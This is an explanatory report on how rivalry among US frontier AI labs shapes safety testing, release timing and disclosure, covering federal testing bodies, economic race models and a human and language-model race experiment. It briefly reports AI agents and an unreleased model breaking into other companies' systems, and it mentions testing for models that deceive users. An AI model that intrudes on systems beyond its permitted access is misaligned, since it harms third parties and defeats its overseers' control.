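# Competition between US frontier AI labs and the government's role in shaping safety disclosure norms

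## The labs, the documents they publish and the officials who test their models

A handful of American companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and behind software agents that write code and operate computers. Each company decides how long to test a new model before outsiders can use it, and how much to publish about the dangers it finds in testing. Since 2024, federal officials have examined some of these models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made such examinations presidential policy. Some states now require large developers to publish safety documents.

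### The companies and what a lead is worth

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. At the end of 2026, the American frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI division), Elon Musk's xAI and Meta (the owner of Facebook). Some lists also include Microsoft.

The lead among the labs can change overnight. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines nine sets of tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later, Google took the lead with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 retook first place with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.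 Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had moved into second place by 17 November. Meta's best model trailed Google's by nine points in late October, though both Meta and xAI had models that beat Google's at office-style knowledge work.

The margins between the top models are thin and depend on settings. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at maximum effort, the setting that lets it use the most computation on an answer. The top models tie at 62 one setting lower.

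Anthropic's finances show most clearly how much money a lead in AI brings in, because the company filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Its revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and most of it came from customers who pay by use, according to Financial Express' summary, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that large customers could reduce or stop their spending. Customers who pay by use can move their work to a rival soon after its model pulls ahead.

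Something like that may have happened over the summer. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue grew 45% on the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers poor by the company's standards. He attributes this partly to a run of Claude models that users disliked while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions customers' worries about data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so the evidence is only suggestive.

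Investors matter because the labs commit money to computing long before they earn it back. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with the $141 billion it has raised. Those investors have reasons to want caution as well as speed. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists legal liability and lost trust among the consequences of a failure, and advises readers to watch whether stronger safeguards slow the company's releases or limit what it earns from its best models.

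The effect of a lead on recruiting is harder to measure. Few people can train such models, and they move between the same few employers. A leading lab can offer them the strongest system to work on and shares that are probably rising. A lead may also help a lab get further ahead. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building the next AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

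Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance a stated public purpose with the interests of stockholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This obligation does not specify how much revenue the directors should give up for a longer round of tests.

### From training to release

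A lab first trains a model, using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers over weeks or months until it makes good predictions and solves problems well. Employees then use the model in their own work, which is called internal deployment. This often happens before any release or without one. At this stage, nobody outside the lab needs to know the model exists.

Safety testing overlaps with internal use. The lab's own testers, and sometimes outside firms, try to make the model help with cyberattacks or weapons, and they watch for behaviour such as deceiving its user. Government testers may also examine the model, which is known as pre-release review. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promote outside evaluation firms, but the labs can limit those firms' access or do without them, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes. An embedded evaluator,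 an outside tester with continuing access to a lab's models and processes much like an employee's, would have a stronger position. Anthropic has said it will accept embedded evaluators.

Testing methods are also not fully settled, especially for agents, which carry out long chains of actions without a person directing each one. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight but still make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester can find only by reading every step.

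The lab's executives then decide whether to release the model, which means making it available outside the company. No federal law obliges them to get a licence first. Labs increasingly release models in stages, giving access to chosen users, or trusted partners, before everyone else. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google offered the model first to people who defend computer networks, through a programme called Fairwind, with wider access to follow. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it had approved. In testing, that model found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Staging gives defenders time to repair such flaws before attackers have the same tool. General release, to anyone who wants to use or pay for the model, may follow later.

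A lab normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, as OpenAI did recently for GPT-6.2 Astra. The card describes what the model can do, how it performed on tests for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and what safeguards the lab has added, such as filters that block certain requests. The lab chooses most of the tests and writes up the results itself.

A safety framework is a lab's plan for models that may not exist yet. In it the lab names the capabilities it considers dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and states what safeguards each level of capability requires. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company supplements with published risk reports. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the lab must tighten security around the model's files and strengthen barriers to misuse before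 going further. The lab sets these thresholds and can revise them.

Labs make safety disclosures to the public through system cards and safety frameworks. When a lab gives a model to government testers or briefs them on its results, it is making a disclosure to officials, and the public may learn nothing from it. Disclosure is also separate from restraint. A lab can publish a long and candid system card when it releases a model it should have held back, or hold a model back for months without telling anybody why.

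### The federal bodies and their powers

The main federal tester is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, that most people know as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026, Trump signed an order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, and the unit's website now gives its name as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its testing agreements with the labs all predate the change, and CAISI remains the more convenient name.

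CAISI cannot compel developers to do anything. NIST describes its role as making voluntary agreements with them and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, mainly hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. According to AP, it has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on how safely AI systems perform had stopped. However, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what they could manage without it.

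Who directs the unit is also unclear. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the unit more money and influence.

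The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, leads the classified side. Executive Order 14409 assigns it to lead work on the benchmark used to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as covered frontier models. The NSA cannot force a lab to provide a model, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a bill introduced on 10 November 2026 would require developers to give the agency access before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, coordinates cyber policy across agencies and helped design the review under the order, but it has no power of its own to command a private company.

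Two other bodies do have legal powers, though Congress gave neither the job of approving AI models. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can forbid a company to supply a technology to foreigners without a licence. It has no general authority over sales among Americans, but a lab with customers worldwide cannot easily separate the American ones from the foreign ones. In June 2026 the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) argues that this showed investors the government can shut the company down. The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection law. It can demand documents and testimony and sue a lab that misleads its customers, but it cannot order a safety test before release.

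### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 agreements

Federal involvement began in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, let outsiders take part in the testing, and report publicly on what the models could and could not do safely, but they faced no penalty for falling short.

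President Joe Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. It invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results. The order did not require them to publish this information. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

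The testing unit, which the Commerce Department set up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, kept operating after the order ended. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service highlights that the agreements did not provide for publishing results and did not cover the other frontier labs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce the institute formed with testers from the NSA and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security.

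In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called it "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Testing continued much as before, although the loss of the word "safety" had led many to expect an end to safety work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI evaluate their models before release and study them afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

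By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article describes every major American lab as taking part, counting Microsoft but not Meta. The centre still had no permanent basis in law. The administration, then in open dispute with Anthropic, had just pushed out the centre's director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months.

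Later steps in 2026 were also voluntary, at least on paper. In August the White House finalized a framework for testing frontier models but kept it from the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the autumn, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, AI executives signed an accord with Trump. They promised voluntary standards and independent auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

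It is unclear whether competition makes labs test and disclose less than they otherwise would, or whether the prospect of government review affects when they release a model or whether they release it at all. Anthropic, for one, is unwilling to slow down alone, and it is also unclear whether a rule binding all competing labs at once would slow the race.

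## Why rivalry can push labs to release too early: models and experiments

Economists give two main reasons why a lab with rivals might release a model earlier than a lab without them. Part of the danger falls on others, so the lab ignores that part. The lab that releases first also wins customers at the expense of slower labs.

### The shared danger and the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the part of the danger that a lab ignores the "hazard externality". Suppose three labs are worth $100 billion each, and one of them could release a model a month earlier by skipping some tests. Skipping them adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would ruin all three. This raises the expected loss by $3 billion, but the lab counts only its own $1 billion. If the extra month brings in $2 billion of new revenue, the lab goes ahead, although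 the three labs together are $1 billion worse off and everyone outside the industry may lose as well.

The prize for being first would speed labs up even if each lab suffered all the harm caused by its own haste. A lab that launches a month before its rivals gains some of their customers, but for the industry as a whole this only moves money between labs. If every lab then hurries by a month, none gets ahead and the extra danger remains. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the prize and the harm that falls on others together lead three racing labs to finish a stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

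### A race worked through in numbers

A simple game shows how the prize can outweigh a risk that falls only on the player who takes it. People played it in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), and language models played it in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

Two players each run a company in a technology race. In every round, both choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves their company forward by 1.0 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it by 1.5. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end wins 100 points, and if the two are level, each gets 50.

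Players also earn a small amount each round. If both choose Safe, they get 1 point each, and if both choose Unsafe, they get 2 points each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earns more in any single round, whatever the rival does.

The cost comes at the end, when the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of this is:

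setback risk = maximum risk × (number of Unsafe moves ÷ number of rounds)

With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds has a 20% chance of losing everything. Players who tie for first place face the same risk. A player who finishes behind faces no such risk and keeps the points earned in the rounds.

These payoffs assume that each player makes the same choice throughout a race of average length. Two Safe players split the 100-point prize and collect 9 points each along the way, for a total of 59 each. If no setback occurs, an Unsafe player facing a Safe one wins the full prize plus 2.4 points in each of nine rounds, for a total of 121.6, while two Unsafe players get 68 each. A Safe player who loses to an Unsafe one gets 5.4. The table shows each player's expected payoff once the setback risk is included.

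| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 59 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

If the rival plays Safe, Unsafe is the better choice as long as the maximum risk is below 51.5%. If the rival plays Unsafe, Unsafe is the better choice up to 92.1%, because a player who chooses Safe loses the race and gets almost nothing. Yet once the maximum risk is above 13.2%, both players would be better off if both played Safe than if both played Unsafe. Between 13.2% and 51.5%, each does better by playing Unsafe whatever the other does, so both end up worse off. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, each should play Safe if it trusts the rival to do the same, and Unsafe otherwise.

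Players can also change their choice during the race, which makes always playing Safe even harder to sustain. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move lets a player finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that move carries a setback risk of under 7% and raises the player's expected total from 59 to about 103 points. When the risk is very high, losing can be the better choice. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who starts Safe against an Unsafe rival and then copies the rival's moves stays half a step behind and avoids the setback. That player collects 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for playing Unsafe from the start.

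### How far two firms go before they stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said when asked that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask how far two such firms would take a dangerous technology before stopping.

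In the model, each firm advances at a steady speed until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever depends on the more advanced technology. This risk stays level or grows as that technology advances, and disappears once both firms have stopped.

A firm deciding whether to go a little further compares two rates. Progress raises its future profits at a certain rate, and continuing exposes all of those profits to disaster at another. It should stop once the disaster rate overtakes the growth rate. Since profits also depend on the rival, Fudenberg and Koh can only say that the technology will end up between two bounds:

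- The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line.
- The upper bound is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed that the rival would stay where it was. This is too optimistic, because a real rival would keep advancing and eat into the gains. If even an optimist would stop there, a realist will too.

Neither firm goes past the upper bound. Each can see at once when the other stops, so neither has a reason to continue.

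One example shows how much further rivalry can push firms to develop a risky technology. The market grows at a rate of 30% per unit of technology, and the more advanced firm takes the larger share. When two firms are equally advanced, competition for market share raises the gain from further progress from 30% to 80%. The disaster rate starts at 20% and grows at a rate of 40% per unit. If the firms always split the market evenly, both would stop after about 1.0 units. When they compete for market share, they stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 units, and at 3.5 units the disaster rate is 80%.

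Real labs cannot watch each other this closely. If a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses ground, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever even though both would prefer to stop together, in which case disaster is certain. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, but each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. The distance by which they overshoot the upper bound shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

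The problem gets worse if each firm suspects that the other would never stop under any circumstances. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes. Detecting a rival's stop faster can make it harder for the firms to stop. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a reasonable rival will soon follow, but it also gives each firm less to lose by continuing until the rival has demonstrably stopped. If both wait for proof, neither stops. In one numerical example, each firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being reasonable. The firms can still stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, but not if it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the news arrives in less than 0.6 periods.

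The assumption that a stop is permanent is hard to accept. A lab can pause training and resume it a month later, so its rivals would need to know both that it had stopped and that it would not restart. Fudenberg and Koh leave this problem for later work. They also assume that both firms know how quickly the danger grows, but real labs disagree about this. Their model covers development rather than release. A lab could stop releasing models but keep training them for internal use, which its rivals would find very hard to detect.

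### More firms, and a race that nobody expects to profit from

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens as more firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster but slows the firm down.

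If more firms divide the same total resources, they devote a larger fraction to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if AGI is built.

A firm can have a rational reason to build AGI even when it expects to lose by doing so, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of earning its builder 100 and a 60% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 100. A firm that builds it expects to lose 20, but if a rival builds it instead, the firm expects to lose 60. A firm that is sure somebody will build AGI anyway therefore prefers to do it itself. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that firms race because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they had taken part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared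 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, and calls the conditions under which firms rush to deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

Rivalry would explain why the heads of AI companies warn the public about the technology while spending billions on developing it. It would also explain why some of them ask for regulation, since a careful company loses less ground to its rivals when a rule binds them all. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors add that a firm can sometimes benefit from committing to go slower, if its rivals believe it, because they then have less reason to hurry.

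Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, extra resources can let firms spend more on safety as well as speed. Limits on computing power could therefore make disaster more likely when there are few firms.

The critical number for the actual labs is unknown because it depends on the value of AGI and the chance of disaster, and estimates of both differ enormously. The model also describes a race that one firm wins once, but the lead among the real labs changes often. If falling behind is only temporary, a lab has less reason to take large risks to avoid it. This could change if the leading lab's AI becomes good enough at AI research to keep that lab ahead.

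### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how two competing firms decide when to release their AI systems. Each firm has a finished system that may be unsafe. It can release the system immediately, or test it first and release it in the next period if the tests find no danger. Tests never raise a false alarm, but they may miss a real danger. An unsafe system causes a disaster as soon as a firm releases it, and the firm then pays for part of the damage and withdraws the system. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins later. Because labs use similar methods, one firm's system is more likely to be unsafe if the other's is.

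The following figures fit these assumptions. Serving the whole market with a safe system earns $100 million per period, and an unsafe release costs $425 million, which the firms split if both release together. There is an 80% chance that both systems are safe and a 20% chance that both are unsafe. Tests always detect an unsafe system, and a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market.

If both firms test, each can expect $40 million, from an 80% chance of earning half the market. If one releases immediately while the other tests, it expects to lose $5 million in the first period and earn $56 million in the second, for a total of $51 million, while its rival expects $24 million. If both release immediately, each expects $37.5 million. Each firm therefore does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does, but if both do so, each expects less than if both had tested. They also expose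 everyone to a 20% risk of a disaster that their tests would have prevented.

The opposite failure, releasing too late, appears when tests are poor and going first brings little advantage. If tests reveal nothing, the only way to learn whether the systems are safe is to release one. If the first firm also keeps only 52% of the market, it expects $36.6 million, while a rival that waits to see the result expects $38.4 million. Each firm would therefore rather go second. If neither gives way, no system is released, even though releasing one would have been profitable. Choi and colleagues define "too late" by the firms' joint profit. Waiting may still be better for society if a disaster would do great harm to everyone else.

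For a given advantage of going first, firms tend to release too early when the danger is moderate and wait too long when it is greater. When the danger is very high, they hold back whether or not they compete. In some cases, releasing early and waiting are both stable outcomes, so two firms that would be willing to wait together can release early only because each fears the other will. Making firms liable for more of the damage helps, but not enough to end such a race, because going first is still an advantage.

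It is uncertain how large that advantage is for frontier labs. Choi and colleagues mention user data that improves the next system, AI's growing role in building its successors, and the difficulty of switching once an assistant has learned a customer's habits. But customers who pay by use can leave quickly. The model also overstates how well a lab can prevent harm by withdrawing a system. A company can switch off a system on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded, and a danger may stay hidden for months before it causes harm.

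### When labs know how far their rivals have got

In Choi and colleagues' model, test results stay private, but real labs reveal something about their capabilities whenever they publish a system card. These disclosures can ease or intensify a race, depending on how close the rivals turn out to be.

The argument goes back to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends. In the model, each team has a level of capability and gives up part of it for safety. The team with the most capability left wins the race, and the less it gave up, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

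In a two-lab version of the model, each lab's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, complete safety requires giving up 1 unit of capability, and each lab cares only about winning without a disaster. If each lab knows only its own capability, its best plan is to give up half of it for safety. A lab with a capability of 0.8 gives up 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster if it wins.

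Now suppose the labs can see each other's capability. The leader can spend its whole lead on safety and still win, even against a rival that spends nothing. If the rival is at 0.2, the leader spends 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the rival is at 0.7, the leader can spend only 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Disclosure makes the race safer if the rival has less than half of the leader's capability, and more dangerous if it has more than half. In this small version, the two effects cancel out on average over all possible pairs. In their fuller model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger increases as teams learn more about one another.

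The leading labs are closely matched, so on this reasoning more disclosure of capabilities would probably intensify the race. But anyone can test a model after its release, so rivals learn little from a system card that they couldn't find out themselves. Information about unreleased models matters more. A lab can describe such a model to government testers in confidence without informing its rivals, which is a reason to treat disclosure to officials differently from disclosure to the public.

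Choi and colleagues cite research by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti in which disclosure can either reduce or worsen a rush to invest first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a pledge by firms to share any enormous profits from AI, which would make losing the race less painful. It finds that knowing one another's capabilities often makes firms more willing to join.

What a lab publishes also matters, because a benchmark score shows rivals how far ahead the lab is, while a full account of its methods lets them catch up. Gan shows that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added, so both reasons for racing would disappear. Real labs keep some of their research private and publish the rest late, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

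### People and language models in the race game

In all of these models, firms calculate well. To see how people behave, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Participants played the race game in pairs, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 based on the results. Before the race, participants chose one of six gambles, which measured their appetite for risk.

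The researchers had predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but from the second round onwards, 56% of choices were Unsafe in both groups. The figure was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. This group had a much larger share of South Africans than the others, and the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics. People's choice of gamble did not predict how they played either.

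The human results are far from what the theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players tend to copy the strategies that earn most. Pham and colleagues put the resulting share of Unsafe moves at 99% when the maximum risk was 10%, 98% when it was 60%, and only 2% when it was 90%. The simulation comes close to the human results only if players respond weakly to earnings and often choose strategies at random.

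The rival's last move did matter. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the worry that one company's haste leads others to rush. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks. When both players had just played Safe, participants who were further behind were more likely to play Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just played Unsafe themselves, the relationship was reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned comparisons had found nothing, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

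The experiment has other limits. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. None of the three risk levels falls between 13.2% and 51.5%, the range in which players who stick to one choice are trapped. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment tests how players respond to the prize but not the hazard externality.

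Pham and colleagues compared the human results with 60 records of play from each of seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. Individual people also varied much more than repeated runs of the same model. Claude Opus 5 came closest to following the arithmetic in the table above. It played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10%, and almost never when the risk was high.

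These rates are weak evidence of how cautious the models are in general. When Pham and colleagues told models to play as a more or less risk-loving executive, the share of Unsafe moves shifted by 50 to 98 percentage points. They also tested whether a small model that was not among the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time.

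The researchers also ran 180 races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16% of moves with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, but adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. The result therefore neither supports nor contradicts Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

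The most useful finding for real companies is that people tend to match a rival's risky move even when they alone would bear the loss from a failure. The experiment cannot show how strong this tendency is at OpenAI or Google. Participants had two minutes for each move and a few pounds at stake, whereas executives, lawyers and safety staff at these companies have weeks to argue about a release and must consider regulators, lawsuits and the company's reputation.

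## What rivalry has done to testing and voluntary disclosure

Many specialists expect competition to make AI more dangerous. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Competition between developers or states tied with dangerous AI capabilities as the most severe risk, at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition, such as more than a million deaths, at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as before. The labs' conduct since 2023 is better evidence than these forecasts, although it rarely reveals their motives.

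### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but only days with o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. Some of them said OpenAI had cut testing to keep up with its competitors Meta, Google and xAI.

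OpenAI had promised to test customised versions of its models, for example by training a copy further on virology, to find out how dangerous they could become in expert hands. The sources complained that it had done this only with older and weaker models. They also complained that it tested "checkpoints", unfinished versions that it then trained further, so the model it released was not exactly the one it had tested.

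Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests faster, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no agreed standard exists for customised testing.

Automation can explain some of the reduction in testing time, since a computer can run in an afternoon what once took a team weeks. GPT-4 was also an unfamiliar kind of system that probably needed longer testing. But automation doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the customised tests, and the sources described cuts to resources as well as time. The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but theirs is still the most direct testimony that a lab shortened its tests because of its rivals.

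Outside testing can also come late. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, credits OpenAI as the only lab to disclose anything on this point. Its reviewers also found that no company had run controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm.

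OpenAI has since slowed down, at least with its strongest models. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By August, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

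A lab in a close race can therefore choose to wait. OpenAI told reporters that the changes were part of a broader tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the break-in. The timing suggests the break-in mattered a good deal.

### Launches on the same day

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The shared date alone doesn't support the conclusion that one company rushed to match the other and cut its tests to do so.

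A lab can finish testing a model and then hold it until a rival acts, in which case competition determines the announcement date but doesn't affect the tests. OpenAI launched GPT-4 and Anthropic launched the first Claude on the same day, 14 March 2023. By then GPT-4 had undergone six months of tests, and Anthropic had had a working Claude since the previous summer.

Chance also produces more shared launch dates than one might expect. If two labs each launch something on 12 randomly chosen days of the year's roughly 250 working days, they have about a 45% chance of sharing at least one date.

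The two September launches may also have had a common cause in Washington. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to keep their new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. If both labs were waiting for the same officials, their waits could easily have ended at the same time, though there is no direct evidence that this happened. If the report is right, the models missed a round of outside testing before release because the US government wanted to test them first, not because either lab was in a hurry.

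Anthropic had already left the British institute out of testing Claude Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September to approved partners only. It told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

Showing that a lab cut its safety work requires knowing which tests it had planned, which it ran, and whether anyone asked for more time. The Financial Times' sources supplied some of this information about o3.

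### Late and missing system cards

In the spring of 2025, two leading labs released models without the usual document about their risks. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published a model card, its name for a system card, on 16 April. In between, it told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

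OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The company told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model.

Both answers depend on a label that the lab chooses. OpenAI's answer is easier to defend, because it had more capable models than GPT-4.1, and a long card for every variant might tell readers little. Google's is weaker, because people with access to an experimental model can misuse it as easily as a finished one.

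xAI was slower than either. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, when it was presenting the model as the best in the world, and published a model card on 20 August. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the gap in public. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, which left outsiders with no results to check. xAI had also promised a final safety framework by May 2025, and published that on 20 August too.

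It is hard to say how much of this is due to rivalry. Labs can launch a model before publishing its card, so a lab in a hurry saves time by doing so, but a badly organised lab would also publish late. The labs may also have given officials information they had not yet made public.

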